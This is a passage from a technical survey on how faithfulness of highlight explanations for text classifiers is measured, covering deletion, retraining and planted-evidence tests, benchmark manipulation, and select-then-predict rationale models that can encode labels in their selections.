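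An attribution has to be turned into a highlight before it can be scored. DeYoung and colleagues either take as many top-scoring tokens as people marked on average in that dataset, or average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Averaging tests how the attribution ranks the words as well as which words it selects. In the toy review, a ranking that starts with "superb" and "moving" has comprehensiveness 0, 0.635 and 0.635 for highlights of one, two and three words, an average of 0.423. If "film" is second and "moving" third, the average falls to 0.212. The percentages suit long documents better than short ones. In one ERASER dataset, texts average 16 tokens, so 5% is less than one token.

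Some models also favour one class when they receive no text at all. Suppose a classifier gives a review 0.95 for "negative" and gives an empty input 0.90. No highlight can then do much worse than a drop of 0.05, and even a useless one looks sufficient. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore use normalized versions, which divide by the drop that the empty input causes. Leaving aside their rule that negative drops count as zero, the formulas are

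normalized sufficiency = 1 − (drop with r alone) / (drop with an empty input)

normalized comprehensiveness = (drop without r) / (drop with an empty input)

After normalization, higher is better for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. A highlight that keeps the probability at 0.93 has a raw drop of only 0.02 but a normalized sufficiency of 0.6, meaning it recovers 60% of the probability lost with an empty input. In the toy review, the empty input causes a drop of 0.635, which gives "superb" a normalized sufficiency of 1 and both adjectives together a normalized comprehensiveness of 1. The correction is least reliable when the empty input causes a very small drop, which is also when it is most needed, because dividing by a very small number magnifies any noise. It also relies on the model's output for an empty text, which is a very unusual input.

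### Removing words and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, show how much unfamiliar inputs can lower a model's accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with a constant, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained a new network on pictures with the same share of pixels replaced, and it reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held enough information to classify most of the pictures, so most of the original drop came from the altered pictures being unfamiliar to the first network. A deletion test without retraining can't separate this effect from the loss of information.

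ROAR ("remove and retrain") computes importance scores for every training and test example, replaces the top-scoring share of each example with an uninformative value, trains a new model from scratch on the result, and measures its accuracy. It repeats this for several shares, with five training runs for each. If accuracy falls faster than it does after random removal, the top-scoring parts of the input were informative.

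One test of a highlight's faithfulness removes the top-ranked variables, retrains the model and measures the change in accuracy. A check of this procedure used artificial data with 16 variables, only four of them informative, and a deliberately bad ranking that put the 12 useless variables at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as variables were removed, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed the same until all 12 useless variables were gone.

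If accuracy stays high, however, either the scores are bad or other parts of the input carry the same information. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) address this in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* by adapting ROAR to text and making it recursive. They mask the top tenth of the tokens, retrain, compute new scores with the retrained model, mask the next tenth, and continue until every token is masked. Suppose many training reviews contain both "superb" and "moving", and the first model uses only "superb". A faithful method gives "moving" a low score for that model, so ordinary ROAR leaves the word unmasked and accuracy stays high. In the recursive version, the retrained model has to rely on "moving", so a faithful method now gives it a high score and the next round masks it. On one set of repetitive hospital records, gradient scores beat random masking only in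 the recursive test.

A single score summarises the result by comparing two curves of accuracy against the share of tokens masked, one for tokens chosen by the method and one for tokens chosen at random. The score is the area between the two curves, divided by the area between the random curve and the accuracy with every token masked. A score of zero means the method is no better than random, and a negative score means it is worse.

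A good score on this retraining test shows that a method tends to find words that matter to models with this architecture trained on this dataset, but it is not evidence about a particular model. Hase and colleagues make the general point that a model trained on masked inputs is a different model from the original. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which a model uses only one input and a method correctly identifies it. After that input is removed, the retrained model reaches the same accuracy with another input, so the test counts the correct attribution as a failure. Recursion helps because the second input is removed in a later round, but by then the model being tested has changed.

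Retraining can also make a faithful method look worse than it is. Madsen and colleagues compute scores for the correct label, so a good method masks "bad" in negative reviews and leaves it in positive ones. A new model can then learn that a visible "bad" indicates a positive review, and accuracy may go up. They argue that this leak can only lower a method's measured faithfulness.

A more basic objection is that retraining measures how much information about the label remains in the data, not what the model used. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, use an example of two random bits, where the label equals the first bit, to prove that the two can differ. Suppose an attribution correctly marks the bit a model treats as important, which is sometimes the second. Removing the second bit leaves the label fully predictable, so the attribution gets a mediocre score. A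 rule that always marks the first bit, whatever the model, removes all the information about the label and gets a perfect score.

The effect also appears in practice, at least for images. Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps with a standard filter that had no access to the picture or the model, so the blurring couldn't add information about either. The blurred maps got better ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons, probably because blurring makes the removed pixels clump together, which destroys more of the picture than removing scattered pixels. On bird photographs, accuracy after retraining was 71% with a random half of the pixels missing and 28% with a random rectangle of the same size missing. Song and colleagues didn't test text, but highlights made of unbroken phrases might have a similar advantage over scattered words.

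### A random highlight as yardstick

Random highlights are easy to produce and are a useful baseline for any of these measures. DeYoung and colleagues report scores for random rankings, averaged over ten runs, next to those of real methods. Without such a baseline, one result from Chrysostomou and Aletras would be misleading. They trained a classifier on Yelp reviews and tested it on both more Yelp reviews and sentences from film reviews. The normalized sufficiency of integrated gradients rose from 0.25 on Yelp to 0.41 on the film sentences, but that of random highlights also rose, from 0.23 to 0.41. The explanations had not become more faithful on unfamiliar text. Any few words from the film sentences were more likely to be enough to preserve the model's prediction, and integrated gradients lost their small advantage over random highlights.

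They recommend trusting a method on new kinds of text only if it beats the random highlight, and measuring its faithfulness by the margin. The requirement is sensible but easy to meet, since a highlight with one relevant word and nine irrelevant ones can pass. Song and colleagues' rectangles also suggest that the random highlight should have the same shape as the real one, so a method that picks phrases should be compared with random phrases.

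### Planting the evidence

The tests so far do without a known correct answer. A planted-evidence test creates one by changing the dataset so that any accurate model must use particular words. Zhou and colleagues' design has four steps:

1. Reassign the labels. With two classes, keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. At r = 0.5, the original text no longer says anything about the label.
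2. Plant the evidence. In beer reviews, they changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" if the new label was positive, and to "a" if it was negative.
3. Train a model on the changed data. Without the planted words, its expected accuracy can't exceed the larger of r and 1 − r, here 50%. Their models exceeded 97% on 1,000 test reviews, which is practically impossible by luck.
4. Check whether the highlight contains the articles.

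Without the first step, the test can go wrong. In an earlier test by other researchers, every picture of a dog had one background and every picture of a bird had another, and the background was supposed to be the correct highlight. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on those pictures could also classify them from the animal alone, so a highlight on the animal might have been correct.

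If a word is planted in only one class, say positive reviews, a model can predict "negative" because the word is missing, and no highlight can mark a missing word. Swapping articles in both classes avoids this, since every review with an article then contains evidence that a highlight can mark.

A harder version includes decoys. Zhou and colleagues split each review in half, and only one half has articles that depend on the label. In the other half, all the articles are "a" or all are "the", chosen at random. The decoys look just like the evidence, but they don't help to predict the label, and a highlight that includes them misleads the reader. (Some select-then-predict models did include them.)

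Failing a planted-evidence test is strong evidence against a method, because the model can't have reached 97% without the planted words, but passing is weaker evidence in the method's favor. Madsen and colleagues consider this design the most valid of the alternatives they review, but warn that a model may behave very differently on texts with an artificial cue. The cue is also unusually simple, since a single article determines the label. Passing is therefore little evidence that the method works on a model that combines a dozen mild hints, and no evidence that it correctly divides credit between words that can replace each other. Zhou and colleagues suggest that, before explaining a real model, researchers train one that must use a known feature and check that the chosen method finds it.

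### Predicting the model's output from the highlight

In a simulation test, a person or a second model sees only the explanation and tries to predict the original model's answer. Treviso and Martins treat this as communication, in which an explainer passes a few words from the text to a second classifier. The score is how often the second classifier's answer matches the first's. A high score shows that the words carry enough information to recover the prediction.

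If people can guess a model's output from the highlighted words, that doesn't prove that the model used those words. A person who sees "superb" will guess "positive" however the model reached its answer, and many other words would lead to the same guess. Pruthi and colleagues use a stricter test, in which a second model gets the explanations only while it learns to imitate the first. It then has to predict the first model's output on new texts without explanations, so the highlights can't simply reveal the answer, and any improvement has to come from what the second model learned about the first. But explanations can also help the second model for reasons that have little to do with faithfulness, for example by directing it to words that are useful for the task anyway.

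Another weakness of the first design is that a highlight can act as a code for the prediction. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, describe a selector that marks a full stop for every positive prediction and a comma for every negative one. A second model trained to read this code can always recover the prediction, even though the highlight doesn't explain it.

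EVAL-X, a test meant to catch such codes, uses a separate evaluator model trained to predict the true labels of texts with random words masked. This evaluator never learned the code, so a lone comma shouldn't help it. Hsia and colleagues got around the test by taking the model's prediction and marking the words in the text that are most typical of that class in the training data. This procedure uses only the model's final answer, so the highlight can't show how the model got there. On film reviews, the evaluator's accuracy was 83.7% with ten marked words and 92.4% with 100, compared with 92.5% for the original model. If a drop of more than 10% is the warning sign, EVAL-X would flag neither set of highlights as a code. These highlights are worse than the comma because they would look quite convincing to a human reader.

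### Raising the score without changing the highlight

Hsia and colleagues also attacked the two ERASER measures, this time leaving the highlights alone. Both measures depend on the model's behaviour on fragments, and fragments are easy to recognise. They trained a detector to tell whether an input is a full text, a highlight on its own, or a text with its highlight removed, and in the last two cases which class the highlight was for. A wrapper around the original classifier then acts on the detector's verdict:

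- For a full text, it returns the original model's output.
- For a highlight alone, it returns a probability of 1 for the class in question.
- For a text without its highlight, it returns 0 for that class.

In the toy review, a perfect wrapper would give even the highlight "film" a comprehensiveness of 0.818 and a sufficiency of −0.182. These are the best possible values for a prediction made with probability 0.818.

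On long film reviews, the real wrapper left the classifier's F1 score at 92.4 and raised the comprehensiveness of attention highlights from 0.18 to 0.89. Random highlights went from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME reached without the wrapper. Sufficiency changed much less because there was little left to gain. The original model was already 85.8% confident on average when it saw only the highlight. (It was also 77.7% confident without the highlight, which says a lot about how repetitive film reviews are.)

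Few developers would build such a wrapper by accident, and it can't be used to raise scores when someone compares several methods on one fixed, honestly trained model. But it shows that scores can't be compared across models, because two models can agree on every real text yet respond quite differently to fragments, which gives the same highlights different scores. Search methods can raise scores even on a fixed model, because they optimise the measure directly. Hsia and colleagues argue that a good benchmark should remain reliable under such optimisation, since people build benchmarks so that others will try to do well on them. They conclude that neither the ERASER measures nor EVAL-X can serve as one.

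### When the criteria disagree

Even without any manipulation, reasonable measures can rank explanations differently. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure called infidelity. Infidelity treats an attribution as a forecast of how the model's score will change when the input does:

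infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

The predicted change is the sum of the attributions for the removed words, and lower infidelity is better. If the test removes one word at a time, the best possible attribution for each word is its deletion score. In the toy review, all four deletion scores are zero, so attributing zero to every word gives an infidelity of zero but no reason to highlight anything.

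Their proof is a small constructed model with four inputs, which one can think of as words. With all four present, the score is 20. Removing one word lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the word. Three attributions compete, and the highlight for each is its two top-scoring words:

| Attribution for words 1 to 4 | Highlight | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
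|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | words 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | words 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | words 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different attribution highest. Word 1 matters most when the other words are present, but words 1 and 2 alone keep only 1 of the 20 points. Words 3 and 4 alone keep 6 points, and removing them leaves only 1. For any two of the measures, there is a pair of attributions that they rank in opposite orders. The model is ordinary in that adding a word never lowers its score. The proof shows that no general argument can rule out such reversals, but it doesn't show how often they happen with trained networks.

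Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreement to ambiguity in the explanations. A highlight could mean that the prediction depends on the highlighted words or that those words are enough for it, and one can be true without the other. They describe eight existing measures by the same three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model response counts as support for the explanation, and how to combine the results. Retraining tests don't fit this scheme because they change the model. Shanklin and colleagues think that no measure is correct in general and that the choice has to be justified by the purpose of the explanation.

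For example, a US lender that turns down a credit applicant must give the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these with Shapley values, which divide the difference in score between the applicant and an approved reference profile among the input variables. The reasons should explain why the lender refused rather than approved the application and show applicants where they fell short, so a profile just above the approval threshold is a better reference than an excellent one. The researchers' procedure allows such a reference, but their published example uses a profile at the 75th percentile of each variable, counted in the favourable direction.

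The setting helps less when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 points of risk, but only together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But fixing either the short history or the high credit use would remove all 4 points, more than fixing either listed factor. If the credit use figure was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Scoring each factor by the effect of fixing it alone would solve this case but fail when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty. Fixing one then changes nothing, so both score zero, as in the toy review. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to score interacting factors.

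The right test of a highlight seems to depend on what the user wants to know. A developer who suspects that a director's name alone can trigger a positive label needs a sufficiency test, which runs the model on only the highlighted words. Someone who wants to know whether the prediction would stand without the name needs to delete it and run the model again. This approach is less useful for anyone who has to publish a single ranking of methods, because a ranking needs one measure and its readers have different purposes.

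### What a fair comparison of the two families would hold fixed

Comparing sufficiency across the two families can't settle the argument over built-in highlights, because a select-then-predict model is sufficient by design. Its predictor sees only the highlight, so removing the rest of the input takes nothing away from it. DeYoung and colleagues call these models inherently faithful and don't compute sufficiency or comprehensiveness for them. Chrysostomou and Aletras score post-hoc methods by normalized sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and select-then-predict models by classification accuracy, so the two sets of scores can't be compared directly.

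Comprehensiveness isn't much better for this purpose. If one deletes the highlight and runs the whole model again, the selector picks other words. In the toy review, it might keep "superb" at first and "moving" after the deletion. The probability would then stay at 0.818, and comprehensiveness would be 0 even though the highlight correctly shows all the words the predictor received. Retraining has a similar problem. Hooker and colleagues warn that if a model selects its inputs, one must mask the inputs it didn't use before retraining, or the new model may start to use them.

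Post-hoc and inherently interpretable methods also usually explain different models. FRESH, for example, was clearly less accurate than the full-text classifier on film-review sentences, so its highlights explain a weaker classifier. Differences in the models' confidence also affect the scores, since comprehensiveness can't exceed the original probability. And a select-then-predict model has been trained on fragments of text, which an ordinary classifier first receives during the test.

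A fair comparison would therefore use the same texts, pretrained network, number and arrangement of highlighted words, and method of removing words. Both models would need similar exposure to incomplete texts and similar tuning effort. Every faithfulness score should be reported with the model's accuracy, so that readers can see how much accuracy is lost by building in the highlight. Ideally, both highlights would explain the same prediction by the same model, but this isn't fully possible because building in the selection changes the model.

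Planting evidence in the data comes closest to a common test for both families, because every accurate model has to use the planted words. Zhou and colleagues tested both attention and select-then-predict models this way, using articles such as "the" as the planted words. They trained the selectors to keep a set share of the words, between 7% and 15% in text where articles made up about 8%. But they scored attention by the share of its weight that fell on the articles, and the selectors by precision and recall. Taking the same share of words by highest attention weight would allow precision and recall to be computed for both.

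## What selecting first guarantees and what it leaves unexplained

A select-then-predict model computes its output as

prediction = P(the words of x that S(x) keeps)

where x is the text, S the selector and P the predictor. The guarantee is that, for a given selection, nothing in the rest of the text can affect the output. One could replace every unselected word and, as long as the selector kept the same words, the prediction would be identical. Liu and colleagues call this the certification of exclusion. It holds if the mask removes words completely, before the predictor's encoder mixes any information. No post-hoc method offers anything comparable for an ordinary classifier.

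The guarantee covers only what the predictor receives, though. The selector reads the whole text, so an unselected word can still change the prediction by changing which words the selector keeps. The highlight also doesn't explain why the selector kept those words.

### A label hidden in the choice of words

Suppose the training data consist of reviews like "superb and moving film" and "dull and tedious film", all of which contain "and" and "film". A selector could keep only "and" from every positive review and only "film" from every negative one. The predictor would learn which word goes with which label, and the model would be as accurate as a classifier that uses the whole text. For a positive review, the highlight would correctly show that the predictor received only "and", but it would not tell a reader why the review counts as positive.

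Training doesn't discourage this. With the earlier penalties of 0.05 per word and 0.02 per switch, once the predictor has become certain of its answers, selecting "and" in the positive review gives a loss of 0.09, the same as selecting "moving". In the negative review, "film" and "dull" both give a loss of 0.07.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, the paper that introduced the EVAL-X test, proved that such codes can be optimal. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many inputs as classes, then joint training with a penalty on length does best by keeping at most one input. They also trained several models on images of handwritten digits and checked the selections with EVAL-X's separate evaluator, which had learned from random subsets of pixels:

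| Method | Accuracy of the model's own predictor | Accuracy of the separate evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (keeps one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X (their remedy) | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Random guessing among ten digits is about 10% accurate, so L2X's single pixel gave the evaluator almost no useful information. L2X's own predictor could still infer the digit from the pixel's position.

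Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, make the idea precise. An explanation encodes the label if

P(label | these words occur, and the selector kept them) ≠ P(label | these words occur)

In the toy data, half of the reviews that contain "and" are positive, but every review from which the selector keeps "and" is positive. If a positive label were equally likely in both groups, all the information about the label would be in the words themselves, and the reader would see what the predictor used.

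*Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (Holvoet, 2025) showed with a fact-checking task that text models can learn such codes too. Each input joins a claim to a Wikipedia passage that supports or refutes it. A BERT classifier trained on the passages alone reached only 56% accuracy. Holvoet then trained select-then-predict models with a penalty for keeping any word of the claim. The best model that kept 10% of the text kept none of the claim and was still 80% accurate. Its predictor received less of the passage than the BERT classifier did, so the additional information must have come from which words the selector chose.

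Holvoet looked for the code and couldn't find it. One highlight was "papua indonesia guinea papua papua guinea papua indonesian papua papua". But part of the signal may be fairly natural. For the claim that the composer Harris Jayaraj is Indian, the selector kept "Indian" from the passage, and keeping matching words signals to the predictor that a match exists.

The penalty forced these models to leave out the claim, but some models did so without it. Among those trained in the ordinary way, a few kept only 2–4% of the claim and reached 75–77% accuracy on the test set. The share of the claim in the highlight ranged from 2% to 94% between runs, so whether a model learns a code can depend on the random seed. (On a harder reading-comprehension task, Holvoet found the same pattern, but all the models were much less accurate, so the evidence there is weaker.)

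Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, tested whether selectors in existing models encode the decision in the positions they keep. They trained a network to predict each model's decision from only the pattern of kept and dropped positions. On long film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, the network was right 69% of the time for Lei and colleagues' model and 54% for FRESH. On news topics, where guessing gives 25%, it was right 41% and 35% of the time. They point out that this doesn't prove the predictors used the pattern. A selector that doesn't encode the decision could also produce a predictive pattern, for example if the verdict tends to come later in negative reviews. FRESH's lower figures are expected, since its training doesn't reward the selector for encoding the decision.

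Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random subsets, keeping each input with probability one half, so that the predictor can't learn from the selector's choices. In the toy data, "and" then occurs equally often in both classes, so a predictor that sees only "and" gives each class a probability of 0.5, and the selector can do better only by sending an adjective. Two radiologists ranked the selections of four methods on 50 chest X-rays, and REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, compared with 3.57 for L2X. These experiments used images and artificial data, so they don't show how well the remedy works on text.

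Holvoet tested a different remedy on text, penalising the predictor and selector when their output differs from that of a classifier trained on full texts and given the same highlight. Without this penalty, the predictor was on average 21 percentage points more accurate than the full-text classifier on highlights that kept 10% of the text, and 11 points more accurate on those that kept 20%. The penalty reduced these gaps to 8 and 3 points. Some of the original gap may exist only because the full-text classifier had never been trained on fragments.

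### Poor early choices that training preserves

A code can develop from a small chance imbalance. Suppose that early in training, 70% of the reviews from which the selector sends "and" happen to be positive. The predictor learns to give "and" a probability of 0.7 for "positive". It still gives 0.5 for "superb", which it has rarely received. For a positive review, the squared error is then 0.09 with "and" and 0.25 with "superb", so training makes the selector send "and" more often, which trains the predictor further on that word. The error could fall almost to zero if both parts switched to "superb", but neither part can lower it by switching alone.

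Researchers call this trap interlocking, and they use the term degeneration when predictions are good but highlights are meaningless. In an example that Liu and colleagues admit to having cherry-picked, the model correctly rates a review as positive about a beer's appearance from a single full stop. Full stops are unrelated to ratings in the original data, but they become related in the data the predictor receives if the selector sends them more often from positive reviews.

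To show how easily this happens, Liu and colleagues removed accuracy from the selector's objective, so the selector kept an arbitrary 10% of each text. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy, while one trained on full texts reached about 58% on the same fragments. The first predictor did much worse on reviews outside the training set, so much of its accuracy probably came from memorisation. The experiment is good evidence that a predictor will learn from meaningless words, but weaker evidence that selectors produce codes that look deliberate in normal training.

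Their remedy adds an attacker, a third network that searches each text for words that lead the predictor to the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can find one in a negative review. Training then teaches the predictor to give both classes equal probability for whatever the attacker finds. Mixed reviews could be a problem, because the attacker may pick out real criticism in a positive review. Liu and colleagues prove that the predictor will still give genuinely positive words at least a 0.75 probability of being positive, provided they are at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones.

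On hotel reviews rated for service, the attacker raised the overlap with human highlights from 33.5 to 47.1 (F1, out of 100), while accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.0%. The poor quality of the original highlights could not have been detected from accuracy. However, Liu and colleagues used a single random seed for their text experiments. *Breaking Free from MMI* tested the same method with five seeds and slightly different highlight lengths, and it improved overlap by only 0.3 to 1.8 points on four datasets, mostly less than the variation between runs.

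Other remedies give the predictor some information about the full text during training, so that it depends less on the selector's early choices. FR, for example, uses one shared encoder for the selector and the predictor. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, it raised overlap on the smell of beer from 49.8 to 69.4 when about 20% of the text was kept. On appearance, with about 10% kept, overlap rose only from 48.8 to 50.8.

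### Evidence the selector used and left out

A highlight can contain a relevant word and still hide the reason for the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but says the writer was "disappointed" that it was so short. The selector has learned that "Iran" goes with negative reviews, and replacing it with "Hawaii" would change the prediction to positive. But the selector was also trained to imitate human highlights, and people avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. It therefore passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which outputs "negative". To the user, the model seems to have given too much weight to one word of criticism, and the user has no way to discover the prejudice. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector.

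Often, though, the selector leaves out evidence because the objective doesn't reward it for including more, as with the second adjective in the toy review. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) addresses this with complement control, in which an adversary tries to predict the label from the words left out, and the selector is trained to make the adversary fail. If the selector keeps only "superb", the adversary can still use "moving", so the selector does better by keeping both. The adversary would also use "Iran" if it were left out, since that word predicts the label by itself.

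*Breaking Free from MMI* changes the selector's objective instead. Its method, N2R, trains the selector to maximise the length of the vector that the predictor's encoder computes from the kept words. The reasoning is that a network produces long vectors for input it has learned to use and short ones for input it treats as noise. One experiment tested an ordinary trained predictor on human highlights in which some words had been replaced with random words from the same text. Once more than 60% of the highlight was genuine, adding more genuine words barely reduced the prediction error, but the vector kept growing. With recurrent networks and five seeds, N2R raised overlap with human highlights from 66.5 to 72.7 for the appearance of beer and from 65.8 to 68.7 for its smell. Combining the old and new objectives gave 75.2 and 71.3.

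Some evidence is harder to recover because it only determines which other evidence matters. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, a heart scan helps to predict whether the patient will die; if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector can read the troponin value, pass the appropriate image to the predictor and leave out troponin. Jethani and colleagues prove that joint training with a length penalty favors this solution. On three artificial datasets, L2X and INVASE kept the deciding variable in 24–62% of cases, while REAL-X kept it in all of them. Irrelevant variables made up 3–11% of REAL-X's selections, compared with 1–3% for INVASE and 19–22% for L2X.

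The result depends on how many inputs the highlight may contain. In an example from Puli and colleagues, there are three random switches, a, b and c. The label equals a if c is on and b if c is off, in both cases with a probability of 0.9. Suppose a highlight may show only one switch:

| Highlight | How often the label equals the value shown |
|---|---|
| Always a | 70% |
| Always c | 50% |
| a if c is on, b if c is off | 90% |

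The highlight in the last row does best, even under EVAL-X. But it hides c, and without c nobody can understand why it shows a in one case and b in another. Complement control wouldn't help either, because once the relevant switch is removed, the remaining two inputs carry no information about the label. For the same reason, the retraining test ROAR gives this highlight a perfect score.

Puli and colleagues prove that the best possible EVAL-X score always belongs to an explanation without hidden information, but a limit on explanation length can make that score unattainable. They propose STRIPE-X, a score that accounts for how much the selection reveals about the label beyond what the selected words themselves reveal, and prove that it ranks every explanation without hidden information above every explanation with it. This makes STRIPE-X a better test in theory, although estimating that extra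 information is itself a statistical problem.

### Words that merely go with the label

A selector trained for accuracy will keep any word that predicts the label, whatever the reason. For example, it may pick words about a beer's appearance to predict the rating for smell. The fault is in what the model has learned rather than in the highlight, which misleads only if a reader takes it as a sensible reason for the label.

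Causal methods try to keep such words out of the selection. INVRAT, short for invariant rationalization, looks for words whose relation to the label stays the same across different parts of the data. CR also selects words by a causal criterion. *Breaking Free from MMI* compares them with N2R on beer reviews, using BERT models that keep about 10% of the text:

| Method | Accuracy, appearance | Overlap, appearance | Accuracy, smell | Overlap, smell |
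|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' design | 91.5% | 25.2 | 84.0% | 32.0 |
| INVRAT | 91.0% | 36.7 | 90.0% | 33.2 |
| CR | 92.4% | 39.0 | 86.5% | 49.1 |
| N2R | 93.5% | 49.9 | 91.0% | 57.6 |

For appearance, the overlap with human highlights doubles from the top row to the bottom, while accuracy rises by two points. The comparison isn't quite even, because the figures for the other methods come from the earlier CR paper. Causal methods also don't always help. In the five-seed comparison with recurrent networks, Inter_RAT, which applies a statistical correction for spurious correlations, scored 51.4 for appearance, while the uncorrected design scored 66.5.

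N2R has the best overlap here, but it has no obvious protection against correlations in the data. If the predictor has learned to use "Iran", that word should produce a long vector too. A better overlap may mean that the model relies on better words, or only that it displays better words.

### The case that these models are not interpretable

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, argue that selecting words before predicting does not by itself make a model interpretable. In their counterexample, an ordinary classifier reads the whole text, and a selector keeps the first word if it predicts "positive" and the first two words if it predicts "negative". A second classifier then learns to recover the prediction from the number of words kept. The combined model can be as accurate as the original classifier and satisfies the exclusion guarantee, but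 it is just as opaque.

Complement control doesn't rule this out. The selector could keep all the informative words and add the first one or two words as a signal, and the predictor could ignore everything except the signal. The ignored words would make the highlight look better. In a version that is harder to spot, the selector keeps the three most positive or three most negative words, depending on the hidden classifier's answer. If a single network were then trained to imitate this selector, its structure would no longer reveal that a classifier was involved.

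Zheng and colleagues conclude that one has to understand the selector, and that taking its highlight at face value is little better than taking a prediction at face value. The counterexample proves that the architecture alone isn't enough. Holvoet's unforced cases matter because the counterexample doesn't show how often ordinary training leads to such models.

To test whether people can understand real selectors, they trained HardKuma and REINFORCE models on film-review sentences and replaced one word at a time with a near-synonym, such as "story" with "narrative". People judged that 91 of 100 replacements left the sentiment unchanged. Among replacements that also left the prediction unchanged, the highlight changed in 33.5% of cases for HardKuma and 22.6% for REINFORCE. With HardKuma, over 70% of the changes affected a word other than the one replaced, often five or more words away.

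These changes make the selector hard to predict, but they don't make the highlights false, since each one still shows what the predictor received. Most changes involved a single word. In a sentence with redundant evidence, like the toy review, a tiny change can decide which of two equally good words the selector keeps. Zheng and colleagues also showed graduate students with machine-learning knowledge ten examples, then asked them to match highlights to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, about what they would get by guessing. The test was demanding because the sentences differed by one word, so someone could fail it and still have a fair idea of what the selector usually keeps.

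### What readers take a highlight to claim

Jacovi and Goldberg attribute the problem to a mismatch between what the model does and what people assume when they see a highlight. A reader may take the highlight as a summary, made before any decision, that contains all the information the decision used, or as evidence chosen afterwards to support the decision. A select-then-predict model appears to produce the first kind of highlight, but it produces neither if the selector has in effect already classified the text.

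The difference matters when someone wants to challenge a decision. Suppose a model rates a long, mixed review of a book holder as positive and highlights only "nice". A user who objects that the model overlooked the complaints about price can't tell whether it did. The selector may have weighed the complaints and then passed on a word that was bound to produce the answer "positive". If the highlight includes both praise and complaints, the predictor seems more likely to have done the weighing, though the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

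Jacovi and Goldberg argue that models that select words first and then predict from them can't guarantee any of the claims people might reasonably attach to a highlight, including that the marked text is sufficient for the decision. This seems too strong for sufficiency. The marked text was sufficient for the predictor, which produced its answer from nothing else. But the model can't guarantee that the text would be sufficient for anyone who hadn't learned how the selector chooses words.

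The proposed predict-select-verify scheme reverses the order of selection and prediction. A classifier first makes a decision from the full text. A selector then looks for words that lead the same classifier to the same decision, and the system checks that they do. The classifier is also trained on randomly highlighted texts to make this check meaningful. Because the selector can't influence the decision, it can't make the decision itself and signal it through the words it picks. The model also loses no accuracy from having to predict from a few words.

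This approach loses the exclusion guarantee, because the decision may depend on any word in the text. For the toy review, "superb" would pass the check and "and" would fail, which is an improvement on the code. But "superb" would also pass without "moving". In a review where the classifier relied on a director's name, a stock word of praise could pass too. The procedure Hsia and colleagues used against EVAL-X marks the words most typical of the predicted class, and it would probably pass often for the same reason.

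### Whether post-hoc methods avoid these failures

Predict-select-verify is close to a post-hoc method with a sufficiency test attached, and post-hoc highlights in general share its strengths and weaknesses. If an ordinary classifier makes its prediction before the highlight is chosen, the highlight can't leak the answer to it. Interlocking can't occur either, because the classifier learned without a selector. But the highlight can still leave out evidence, as when single-word deletion gives both adjectives of the toy review a score of zero. An ordinary classifier also learns accidental correlations as readily as any other.

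The protection against codes also disappears if the post-hoc method trains its own predictor. L2X and INVASE train one selector for a whole dataset to make explanations fast, and they learned codes because they trained a new predictor together with the selector. Using the original classifier to judge the selections prevents this, but then the classifier has to respond to fragments it was never trained on. Training on random subsets solves much of that problem for both families. It doesn't stop a selector from basing its decision on one word and passing on another that looks convincing by itself, as with "Iran" and "disappointed".

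Post-hoc methods can also miss evidence that is known to matter. Zhou and colleagues ran their planted-evidence test on pictures too, using an artificial mark, such as a watermark, as the evidence. SHAP did best of five methods, but when the marked area covered 40% of the picture, SHAP gave that area on average only 69% of the attribution, although the models had to rely on it almost entirely.

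## Which family does better on text classifiers

Select-then-predict models do better than post-hoc methods on some text classification tests and worse on others, and the choice of method within a family usually matters more than the choice of family. Most of the experiments also change the network or the number of highlighted words along with the family, so a difference in results may not be due to built-in selection.

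### Guessing the classifier's answer from a few words

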